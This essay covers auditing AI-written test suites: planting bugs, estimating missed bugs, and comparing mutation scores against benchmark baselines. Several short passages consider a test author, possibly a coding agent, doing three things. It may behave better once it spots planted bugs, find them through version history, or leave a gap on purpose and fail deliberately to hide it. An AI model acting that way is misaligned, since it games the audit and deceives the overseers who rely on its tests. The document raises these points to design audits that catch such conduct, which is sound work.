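Written reports are harder to score, because an author who calls everything buggy will report every planted bug. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked twelve models to judge hardware designs without running them. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. An audit that counts reports therefore needs code without planted bugs as controls. A person should read any bug reports about the controls, since some may describe real bugs.

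A report should also identify the planted bug. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but gave the right reason for only 41%. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a similar case from a test of whether language models notice faults planted in research claims. One model objected to 10.9 versus 11.0, but the planted fault concerned 29.8 versus 30.8.

### Planting, recording and removing the bugs

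1. Write the bugs. Good sources are the project's old bug reports and requirements that are easy to misread.
2. For each bug, write a private test that fails on the seeded code and passes on the clean code. This proves that some test can catch the bug.
3. Enter each bug in a register, with its location, the exact change, the requirement it breaks and its private test. Seal the register before the audit starts.
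4. Run the audit. For bugs planted after the freeze, use a separate copy of the program for each one.
5. Open the register and score every bug in it, including any whose run went wrong.
6. Remove every planted bug and check that it is gone.

In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated steps 1 and 2 to build a benchmark. They recorded which functions each existing test runs in six Java projects, and had a coding agent put a bug into one of those functions. They then rebuilt the project and ran the test again. If the test still passed, the agent got the result and tried again. Once the bug made the test fail, they removed the test's contents so that the agents they later evaluated couldn't copy it. The benchmark has 1,300 cases and cost about $16,500 (about $13 per case). Many cases are variants of one bug with different code around it, so the cost per distinct bug is higher.

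An auditor who copies this method should confirm the bugs with private tests written by someone else, because a suite used to confirm the bugs would catch all of them by construction. If a coding agent writes the private tests, some valid bugs will be lost because the agent fails to write a test that exposes them. Qi and colleagues told agents the type and location of each bug and asked for a test that exposes it. The best set-up, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases on average.

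Sealing the register stops the auditor from dropping awkward bugs after seeing the results. The auditor can do this by giving a third party a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody edits it. The auditor should also settle any doubts about a bug before seeing the results. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, had an expert review their planted defects before seeing how an AI auditor judged them.

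The worst outcome of an audit is that a planted bug reaches customers. With late planting, the auditor can delete the seeded copies, which should never have been on a machine that can release software. Early planting is riskier because the author works on the seeded code and may save changes on top of it. To check that the planted bugs are gone in that case, the auditor compares the code with the clean version line by line, accounting for every difference, and runs all the private tests, which should now pass.

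A less obvious danger is that one of the author's tests may assert the planted behaviour. That test will fail once the bug is removed, and someone who doesn't know about the audit, or a coding agent assigned to fix failing tests, may then put the bug back to make it pass. The auditor should also run the author's suite on the clean code, and correct or delete any such test before handing the project back.

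### Estimating how many real bugs remain

Planted bugs can also give an estimate of how many real bugs the suite misses, by the method that Mills described in 1972. Say the auditor plants S bugs and the suite catches s of them. The program also contains an unknown number N of real bugs, of which the suite catches n. If the suite catches real bugs at the same rate as planted ones, then:

n / N ≈ s / S, and so N ≈ n × S / s

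Suppose the auditor plants 20 bugs and the suite catches 15 of them, along with 6 real bugs. The estimated number of real bugs is 6 × 20 / 15 = 8, so the suite missed about 2.

In an audit with a validity filter, the filter will remove the tests that expose the 6 real bugs. Whoever reviews the removed tests has to count bugs rather than tests, since one bug can make many tests fail.

The estimate is rough even if the assumption holds. With 15 of 20 seeded bugs caught, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 51% to 91%, which puts the total between about 7 and 12 real bugs. That range ignores the role of chance in which real bugs the suite caught. The formula is also unhelpful when n is zero, because it gives zero whatever the catch rate. There could still be real bugs, since a suite that catches three bugs in four would miss both of two real bugs about 6% of the time (0.25²).

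Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, estimates the total number of bugs without planting any. It uses the overlap between the bugs that independent test suites catch. If one suite catches 6 real bugs, another catches 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 8 / 4 = 12. Two suites from similar models probably share blind spots, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

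*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) objects that all such methods count the wrong thing, since users care about the chance of running into a bug that nobody has found. Two missed bugs could mean a wrong total on every receipt or a misprint on a report that nobody opens, so converting a count into that chance requires knowing how people use the software, which is hard to estimate.

### Whether planted bugs are as hard to catch as real ones

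The estimate assumes that planted and real bugs are equally easy to catch. Cameron (2013) says in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the discovery rate for planted bugs represents the overall effectiveness of testing only if the planted bugs are representative of the real ones. If the suite in the example caught real bugs at half the rate of planted ones (37.5%), its 6 catches would imply 16 real bugs, with 10 missed instead of 2.

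*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions directly. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how hard an error was to find by the average time until the program failed. Both planted and original errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the view that the two kinds are about equally difficult. That evidence seems weak, since two groups can both include hard errors and still have very different averages.

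Two other assumptions failed. Some errors were harder to find than others of the same type, and a planted error sometimes corrected an original one. Planting each bug in a separate copy of the code stops planted bugs from interfering with each other, but a planted bug can still cancel a real one.

Auditors can account for unequal difficulty by grouping the bugs by difficulty. Suppose the suite caught all 10 easy planted bugs and 5 of the 10 hard ones. If it also caught 2 easy real bugs and 4 hard ones, the estimate is 2 × 10/10 + 4 × 10/5 = 10 real bugs in total, compared with 8 without the groups. This works only if someone can judge how hard a bug is without relying on whether the suite caught it.

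Evidence suggests that automatically injected bugs are easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, which are tools that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The fuzzers used more than 80 years of processor time and found most of the injected bugs in many of the programs tested. Those programs also contained at least 50 publicly known real bugs, but the fuzzers found none of them.

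That comparison isn't entirely fair. Most of the real bugs show up reliably only with a memory checker, which the experiment didn't use, and 17 need command-line options that it also left out. But the bugs' location mattered too. In three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs (about 85%) were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The injection tool could place bugs only along a path that a sample input had taken. WitnessGym's method could have a similar bias, since it injects bugs only into functions that an existing test runs. An auditor should therefore put some bugs in rarely used code, even if the private tests for them take longer to write.

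In Mahmud's experiment, twelve models reviewed 42 designs that each had both a real bug from AI-written code and a simple mutant. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the mutant in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to spot because each changes one visible symbol, while an AI-written bug sits inside code that a model generated to look right. This explanation depends on reading the code, which a test suite doesn't do, so the gap could be larger or smaller for tests.

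The choice of planted bugs can determine the result of an audit. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several small functions and asked AI models to review them. Some bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade, such as a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. In one set of runs, all five reviews of an interest-rate function objected to an assumption about sorting, missed the wrong formula and declared the code correct. An auditor could get almost any score by choosing among such bugs, which is a good reason to settle the mix before the audit and publish it afterwards.

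### What a clean result is worth

A suite that catches every planted bug may still have a substantial miss rate. If it misses a fraction m of such bugs, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that it catches all k is (1 − m)^k. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^k = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Planted bugs, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
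|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a suite catches all 10 planted bugs, the auditor still can't rule out that it misses one such bug in four. For larger audits with no misses, dividing 3 by the number of bugs closely approximates the upper bound on the miss rate. With 30 bugs, a single miss raises that bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

Zhai and colleagues published a clean result of this kind. They wrote 12 pairs of programs with formal proofs, one sound and one defective in each pair, and all 24 proofs passed the proof checker. An AI auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. The researchers give a 95% interval of 75.8% to 100% for each proportion, so the auditor might still miss almost a quarter of such defects. (The formula above gives 22% for 12 bugs. The small difference arises because they used a two-sided interval and another method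 of approximation.)

The bound holds only for bugs drawn in the same way as the planted ones. If all 59 planted bugs are in the payment code, a perfect score gives no bound for bugs in the nightly reports or in a gap the test author left on purpose. Near-copies don't count as separate draws, so ten versions of the login bug that the same test would catch give about as much evidence as one.

### Recognisable and reused bugs

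An author who spots a planted bug may realise that an audit is under way and take more care than usual. This is a problem only if the bugs are planted before the suite is frozen, because the author can't change the tests after that.

Bundt and colleagues warn that injected bugs can have unnatural variable names or logic that doesn't fit the rest of the program. Their experiments also show that a shared pattern can make injected bugs much easier to find. Many of the bugs crash the program only when part of the input equals a particular number. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs on its own, but 655 when it had a list of the constants in the program.

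Bugs made by more recent methods are harder to recognise as artificial. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell the system's synthetic bugs from real ones. They were right 55% of the time and recognised only 45% of the synthetic bugs. Qi and colleagues found that two models had difficulty telling WitnessGym's injected changes from historical bugs. An auditor can run a similar check by mixing the planted bugs with old ones from the project and asking an independent model to identify the planted ones.

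Even a natural-looking bug can be easy to find using information from outside the code. A coding agent may be able to read the project's version history, where the planted change would be the latest entry, or download a clean release and compare it with the altered code. The auditor should therefore remove the history and block access to other copies. If the project is public, the model may also have seen the correct code in training, so private code is safer than a well-known library.

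Using the same bugs in every audit makes results easier to compare, but only while the bugs stay secret. Once the author learns which ones the suite missed, they can add a test for each, and the next score will mostly measure those additions. Published bugs may also end up in the training data of later models. Rewriting the surrounding code doesn't fully solve this. WitnessGym's variants of a bug all fail the same private test, so an author who kept such a test from an earlier audit could use it to catch a new variant. A reasonable compromise is to give the author only the total score, retire any bug whose details have come out, and write replacements from the same mix of types and locations.

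### Planted bugs and AI-written tests so far

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 use planted bugs to check AI-written tests, and none seems to combine secret bugs, a sealed register and a published detection rate for the suite. Most recent work evaluates reviewers instead.

Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, comes fairly close. In this system, AI agents write their own tools for analysing X-ray data and tests for those tools. A new tool has to pass automatic checks, including its tests, and then a code review by a model from a different provider. To measure these safeguards, Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and added 69 changes without planted defects as controls.

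| Planted change | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by review | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, with a test that exposes it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result, with a test that misses it | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| All defects, including other kinds | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Controls | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The wrong results included confusing degrees with radians and reversing the sign of an angle. The automatic checks stopped such an error only when the accompanying test exposed it. But Zhou planted the tests along with the errors, so these figures don't measure how often an agent's own tests would have caught the errors.

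The review stopped nearly everything else, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, mostly on the grounds that their tests were incomplete. Many of these objections were about real weaknesses. When Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer, they caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected 0 to 40 of the controls. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls.

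*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. The project checked its tests by recreating particular failures and confirming that the matching tests failed. These failures were not secret, and the study gives no detection rates.

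The study describes a mistake that could easily happen in a seeded-bug audit. One report in the project calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total. If a suite catches 15 of 20 planted bugs and the runs for three of the other five stop without a result, the same mistake would raise the reported catch rate from 75% to 88%.

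## What scores AI-written suites reach

Before calling an AI-written suite suspiciously weak, an auditor needs a baseline, meaning the scores that comparable suites reach on comparable faults. A suite that kills 55% of mutants would be far below every model's average in a recent study of Python classes, but about the best result so far in a recent benchmark of whole applications.

### Whole applications, tested from a specification

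TestSuiteBench, by Egashira and colleagues, is probably the best current baseline for coding agents. It contains 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++, from small utilities to the SQLite database. For each one, an agent must write a complete test suite from a written specification, without seeing the program. The median application has about 7,000 lines of code, a specification of about 5,600 words and 679 reference tests.

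The applications and their tests come from ProgramBench. The researchers removed tests that were flaky or needed the internet, and had an agent write a specification covering every behaviour the remaining tests check. Agents then wrote trial programs and test suites from this specification. The researchers traced each failure to the agent or the specification, and revised the specification until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures of generated tests.

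They made the mutants as follows:

1. For each section of the specification, choose up to six reference tests that check it, preferring tests that belong to few other sections.
2. For each chosen test, have an agent change the program so that it violates that section and the test fails.
3. Run the whole reference suite on the results, and keep the three mutants per section that break the fewest other tests.
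4. Have an agent narrow any mutant that still breaks unrelated tests.
5. Drop a mutant if the chosen test doesn't kill it, or if more than 20% of the other tests do.

This produced an average of 74 mutants per application. The last two steps raised the share of mutants that exactly one reference test kills from 32.4% to 73.0%. On average, 0.17% of the other tests kill a given mutant.

To kill such a mutant, a suite usually has to check one particular requirement with an input that exposes the change. It will seldom kill one by luck, as it might with a crude mutant like mutant 5 of `may_refund`.

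| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program | Cost per suite | Minutes per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19.0 |
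| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4.0 |

The fourth column comes from a separate task, in which the same agents built the software from the same specifications. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the column isn't directly comparable with the mutation score. A mutant that fails one of 679 tests passes more than 99.8% of them, so it is closer to correct than a typical program from any of these agents. A suite that misses half of these mutants might still catch many of an agent's own, larger mistakes.

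### What holds these scores down

Doubt about the expected results explains little of Sol's low mutation score. When the researchers also gave Sol the working program, so it could run any command and see the output, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

Reasoning effort matters far more. Raising it from low to extra high added about 15 points to Sol's score and increased the cost per suite from $0.45 to about $2.40. An auditor who compared a low-effort suite with a high-effort baseline would see that gap even if nothing was wrong.

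Suite size also partly explains the scores. Sol's suites had about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites. Opus's had only 9% fewer but still missed 45% of the mutants, so the choice of tests must also matter. Both models did worse when the specification had more sections, especially Sol.

Some agents checked their own work without being asked. Opus tried to write a program to run its tests against in 149 of the 165 tasks and made mutants in 33. This might help explain its lead, but the pattern isn't consistent. Sol wrote a program in only 4 tasks and never made mutants, yet it scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wrote a program in 58 tasks and made mutants in 4.

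The quality of the specification matters even more. For 30 applications with extensive official documentation, the researchers gave Sol that documentation instead of their own specification. Sol wrote 40% fewer tests, and its score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A very low score can therefore occur because the test author was never told what the program should do.

The models also miss many of the same faults. Of 12,130 mutants, Opus killed 6,584, and adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised the number killed to only 7,134. The other 4,996 (41%) survived all three models' suites, while all three killed 3,080 (25%). An auditor learns little about a particular suite from a surviving mutant that every model misses, and more from one that comparable suites always kill.

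### Three faults that got through

One of several misses the researchers print involves ast-grep, a code search tool that can generate completion scripts, which let a command shell finish half-typed commands. One mutant returns the script for the Zsh shell when the user requests the script for another shell, Elvish. Opus's suite requests the Elvish script but checks only that the result is long and mentions the commands. The Zsh script passes both checks, so the mutant survives. Sol's suite never examines an Elvish script.

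Another mutant of ast-grep ignores JavaScript "await" expressions, but only when the user gives no path and the tool searches the current folder. Opus tested "await" in Python and tested JavaScript with a different pattern, and it named a file each time, so no test combined JavaScript, "await" and an omitted path.

The third mutant is in cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters. The mutated program crashes when the user asks for all characters in bold. Opus tried that option and caught the fault. Sol tried only the option for occasional bold characters.

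The Elvish test has the right input but a weak assertion, like suite A in the refund example. The other two misses come from inputs the tests don't include. Both suites lack the input for "await", but only Sol's lacks the one for the bold characters. All three misses look like ordinary oversights, though a deliberate gap could look the same.

### How far to trust this baseline

Egashira and colleagues list several limitations. Their mutants cover only a sample of the requirements, so a suite can leave the others untested without penalty. Each mutant breaks a single requirement, and the mix of mutants may not resemble real faults. The specifications are much more detailed than documentation usually is, so agents may do worse in practice. Errors in the reference programs carry over into the specifications and tests. The benchmark also covers only command-line applications in compiled languages.

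Choosing mutants that a single test kills could also favour faults that appear only for that test's exact input. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the underlying logic, and compared mutants made with and without this instruction. In hostctl, a tool that manages lists of internet hosts, the mutant made without the instruction fails only if the three domain names are site1.test, site2.test and site3.test. The mutant made with it drops all but the first of three domains, whatever their names. In a later check, they also removed mutants with hard-coded inputs.

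There are two further reasons for caution. The prompt told agents that their suites would go through mutation testing, which ordinary users are unlikely to do. Sol also helped build the specifications and mutants on which it was later tested, although its score shows little sign of an advantage.

### Single classes and functions

Scores are much higher when the model writing the tests can read a small piece of code. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, researchers used ten model set-ups, each with four prompts, to write tests for 100 Python classes. They scored the resulting 4,000 suites with Cosmic Ray's standard operators. Among suites that ran, the average mutation score for each combination of set-up and prompt was between 84.3% and 96.2%. Median line coverage was 100% for all 40 combinations.

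The choice of model mattered about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt, but both effects were small. The model accounted for 2.2% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 0.6%. Particular pairings of model and prompt accounted for another 2.4%. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking averaged from 84.3% to 94.3%, depending on the prompt.

Chance and differences between the classes account for the remaining 95% or so of the variation. A baseline from different code could therefore be more misleading than one from a different model.

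The combinations differed far more in whether their suites ran at all. The share of classes with a working suite ranged from 7% to 84%, and the highest score, 96.2%, comes from just seven classes. Most of the Claude failures occurred because the prompt miscapitalized some class names and the models copied the mistake into the line that loads the class.

Averages over different sets of classes can also hide a setting's effect. With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-5.2 produced working suites for 46 classes without reasoning and 78 with it. On the 41 classes where both versions worked, the version with reasoning scored 1.4 points lower. A fair comparison of two suites uses only the code for which both run. The same problem affects the human-written suites, which killed 88.3% of mutants in the 82 classes where they ran, and the researchers warn against concluding that the models beat people.

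Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* that a suite a model wrote for one Java function reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants.

A less extreme failure involved a function that checks whether a date is valid. The model tended to test day 0 of April, which is invalid, and days well inside the month, but not 1 April, so it missed a mutant that rejects the first day of the month. With a plain prompt, its suite for this function killed 53% of the mutants, and the score stayed the same over four rounds.

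The MutGen system gives the model the mutants that its tests miss and prompts it to write new tests. It also replaces the comments in the code with a short summary and prompts the model to repair tests that fail. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B on 104 functions from a Java version of HumanEval and 100 solutions to harder LeetCode problems.

| Method | HumanEval functions | LeetCode functions |
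|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.9% | 69.9% |
| MutGen, one run | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| MutGen, after four rounds | 93.3% | 94.7% |

The last row pools all mutants, while the others average over functions. All the figures exclude functions where MutGen and an older tool, EvoSuite, both killed every mutant, so the averages are lower than they would be with those functions included.

When Wang and colleagues removed MutGen's components one at a time, the score fell most without the summaries and less without the surviving mutants. They also scored MutGen's tests on the same mutants the model had seen, so the gain doesn't show how many new faults the extra tests would catch. An auditor who suspects that the suite's author had access to the mutants should make a fresh set.

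The repair step also carries a risk. When a test expects one value and the program returns another, the researchers prompt the model to replace the expected value with the returned one. They assume the program is correct. If it isn't, this step turns a test that reveals a fault into one that passes only while the fault remains.

### Why scores from different fault sets don't compare

In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) mutated eleven short programs in Structured Text, a language for the controllers that run industrial machines. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote suites that killed 93 of the 108 mutants (86.1%). They report 94.4% for Gemini 2.5, but that model's results for the individual programs add up to only 92 kills (85.2%).

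| Source | Code under test | Faults | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Whole applications, seen only through a specification | Made by agents, one requirement each | 19.3% to 55.5% |
| *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* | Python classes, code in view | Fixed operators | 84.3% to 96.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Java functions, code in view | Fixed operators | 69.9% and 77.9% (plain prompt) |
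| Kabir and colleagues | Short control programs, code in view | Fixed operators, about ten faults per program | 86.1% (two models) |

This table does not show that GPT-5.2 writes better tests than Claude Opus 5, because the tasks differ in size and in what the test writer could see. The mix of faults alone can also produce a gap of this kind. A suite that kills 98% of easy mutants and 40% of hard ones scores 92.2% if 90% of the mutants are easy (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%), but 45.8% if only 10% are easy. The lower detection rates for agent-made mutants in *SWE-Mutation* fit this pattern.

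The rules for counting differ too. TestSuiteBench removes invalid tests before counting kills. Kabir and colleagues count a kill whenever a mutant's output differs from the value a test expects, and they describe no filter for tests that also fail on the original program. A reference test kills every TestSuiteBench mutant, so none are equivalent to the original program, while Cosmic Ray's mutants may include some that are.

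A suite can also have a good average and still test one program badly. One of the eleven control programs steps through a sequence of signals, and a fault in it may not show until the program has run for several cycles. GPT-5.2's suite killed 5 of its 10 mutants and Claude's killed 1. On the other ten programs, GPT-5.2's suites killed 88 of the 98 mutants and Claude's killed 92.

Claude missed seven mutants that changed a comparison. At least six were in the sequencer, so the problem is more likely to be behaviour that unfolds over time than comparisons themselves. A breakdown by mutation operator alone would have hidden this, so auditors should sort surviving mutants by both operator and part of the program.

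### Building a baseline for one audit

Published scores give a rough idea of what is normal. To judge a particular suite, an auditor should compare it with suites that the same model wrote for similar code, scored on the same faults.

1. Record how the author produced the suite: the model and its version, the reasoning effort, the prompt, the tools, and whether it saw the code, a specification or both.
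2. Have the same model write several new suites under these conditions, preferably for the same code. It must not see the suite under audit.
3. Run all the suites on one set of mutants, made by someone who had seen none of them.
4. Compare the scores for each kind of fault and each part of the program, as well as in total.

A low score can be stronger evidence when the audited suite is compared with more new suites. If the audited suite is of the same kind as the k new suites and there are no ties, its chance of scoring lowest is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 20% with four new suites and 5% with 19. At the average costs in TestSuiteBench, 19 suites would cost about $200 with Claude Opus 5 or $17 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

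Luck plays a larger role when the auditor also compares suites on each kind of fault separately. With ten kinds, an ordinary suite compared with 19 new ones would come last on at least one kind about 40% of the time if the kinds were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Coming last on one kind is therefore only a reason to look at the tests.

Rewriting the tests for the same code avoids most doubts about what counts as similar code. Otherwise, the auditor should choose code of similar size, in the same language, with similar amounts of stored state and error handling. How well the model knows the code may also matter. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, had eight models write tests for small public programs, and then for copies in which one changed line altered the behaviour. Of the 119,163 tests for the changed copies, 23,977 failed, and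 more than 99% of those passed on the original program.

One of the original programs counts the different strings in its input. The altered copy ignores the last string, so it should report 9 for a certain input, but GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expects 10. Haroon and colleagues think the models were relying on patterns from their training data. That is plausible, although the models weren't told what the altered program was for and could have taken the change for a mistake. In either case, a baseline from well-known public code may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private code.

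A baseline won't reveal a gap that the model leaves every time, because the new suites will have the same gap and the audited suite will look normal. Suites from other models can help only to a degree, since 41% of the TestSuiteBench mutants survived the suites from all three models compared.

A suite whose score matches its baseline is only typical for its author and may still miss a great deal. Among suites from a single model, a higher score may be only a weak sign that a suite catches more real bugs.

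### Patterns that call for a closer look

The auditor should compare suites by kind of fault. For example, suppose the auditor makes 180 mutants of the shop's till program and has 19 new suites to compare with.

| Part of the program | Mutants | Killed by the new suites, on average | Killed by the audited suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and comparisons | 60 | 45 | 47 |
| Calculations | 60 | 51 | 53 |
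| Error handling | 50 | 20 | 22 |
| Checks on suspended employees | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 124 (68.9%) | 122 (67.8%) |

The total is one point below average, which wouldn't raise suspicion on its own. But the audited suite kills none of the ten mutants in the suspension checks, where the others usually kill eight. A suite that never suspends anybody would miss all ten at once, so the chance of this result is higher than the one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) expected if the mutants were independent. The author may have forgotten one scenario, and the auditor should read those tests before assuming anything worse.

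The new suites score no higher on error handling, so the low score there needs no special explanation. Shi and colleagues also found that AI-written tests seldom trigger the code that runs after an error.

Several patterns deserve a similar check:

| Pattern | Ordinary explanation to check first |
|---|---|
| Nearly all tests are valid, but the score is far below the same model's other suites | Low reasoning effort, a vague specification or too few tests |
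| The suite misses one kind of fault throughout, while comparable suites catch much of it | One missing input or scenario |
| Coverage is full, but most mutants survive in code that the tests run | Weak assertions, or inputs far from the boundaries |
| Mutants survive that every comparable suite kills | A test that the filter removed because it was flaky |
| A test uses the right input but asserts something that would hold for almost any output | A hurried check, like Opus's Elvish test |
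| The score is far above the baseline but falls on a fresh set of mutants | The author saw the first set, or used the same tool to improve the tests |

Whether a large gap between the share of valid tests and the share of mutants killed is unusual depends entirely on the comparison. In TestSuiteBench, 94.4% of Sol's tests were valid and its suites killed 37.7% of the mutants, so a large gap is normal for that model. The same gap would be odd if 19 new suites for the same code all killed more than 60%.

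Suite size alone is a poor indicator of weak tests. In the Python experiment, suites with more tests tended to have slightly lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.31). A large suite can contain many versions of one easy check, so auditors should check which behaviours the tests cover.

When one of these patterns appears, an easy next step is to give the same model the neglected requirement and ask for a test of it. If the new test kills the mutants, the model was able to write it. If repeated attempts fail, the model is more likely to be unable to write one. A model that is hiding a gap could also fail on purpose, so the auditor should ask a different model for the same test.

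## Whether a mutation score predicts the detection of real bugs

The scores in the previous section all count artificial faults. Auditors care about these scores mostly as a guide to real bugs, so they need to know whether a suite that kills more mutants also catches more of programmers' mistakes.

Researchers argued for years about whether mutation scores predict real bug detection, using tests written by people and by older test-generation tools. Most of their evidence consists of correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. A coefficient of 0 means that bug detection doesn't tend to rise with mutation score, and 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are weak, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

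### Bugs that developers fixed

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. Developers who fix a bug usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. The researchers used these tests to build 480 pairs of suites that differ by a single test, with only the second suite in each pair exposing the bug. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the second suite should kill more mutants than the first.

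The mutation score rose in 362 pairs (75%), whereas statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%). In the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score still rose in 153 (59%), so it reflects some improvements that coverage does not. But in those 258 pairs the bug-exposing test killed only two extra mutants on average. The experiment had roughly 640 mutants per bug, so catching a real bug might raise the score by about 0.3 percentage points.

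For 95 of the 357 faults (27%), the bug-exposing test killed no extra mutants, so the coupling effect did not hold for them. Just and colleagues examined all 95 by hand and concluded that 25 needed stronger versions of existing mutation operators and 7 needed new operators. They could not think of a suitable operator for the other 63.

The researchers also ran 35,141 automatically generated test suites and found that suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real bug. Four of them later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which describes this correlation as moderate to strong.

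### The argument over suite size

A suite of 1,000 tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more bugs than a suite of 10, so mutation scores and bug detection could rise together just because some suites are larger. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) raised this problem for coverage, using 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests drawn from the developers' tests of five Java projects. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, coverage correlated moderately to strongly with the share of mutants killed, but only negligibly to moderately among suites of equal size. The experiment measured effectiveness with mutants, so it couldn't show whether mutants predict real bugs.

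Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, studied 231 real faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 test suites of random sizes from the pool. They then drew 10,000 more at each of 20 fixed sizes. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed.

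In the same experiment, however, the top 10% of suites by mutation score were often more likely to catch the fault than random suites of the same size. Where this difference was statistically significant, it averaged 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. The difference was not significant for 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults.

Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to how few mutants behave like any given bug. Only about 1% of the mutants had an Ochiai similarity above 0.5 to the fault under study. But for half of the faults, the closest mutant had a similarity of at least 0.9. A mutation score combines that one informative mutant with hundreds of others.

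Chen and colleagues object to fixing the size at all. Developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests, so random suites of equal size are a poor model of real ones. There is also a statistical problem. A suite either catches a bug or doesn't, and if nearly every suite in a sample catches it, the mutation score has almost nothing left to predict. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is:

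r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that catch the bug, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half of the suites catch the bug and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

The pool for one bug, Closure-100, has 6,068 tests, 23 of which expose it. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 23, which limits the correlation to 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.31 is therefore more than half of the maximum. Another bug is exposed by 42% of the tests, so practically every suite catches it and the correlation is zero.

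This objection seems right about the size of the coefficients, though it doesn't prove that the underlying link is strong. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared strategies for building suites one test at a time. The best strategy was to add tests until the suite reached full coverage, then add tests that kill surviving mutants. At every size, these suites caught at least as many real bugs as those built with the other strategies, including random selection. The two sides largely agree on this point, since both found mutants useful for choosing which tests to add.

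### The replication with AI-written suites

Zhao and colleagues repeated the investigation for AI-written tests. They used 11 models from six developers, including Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Two of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which makes 13 settings. They selected 318 methods from Defects4J that had contained a real bug.

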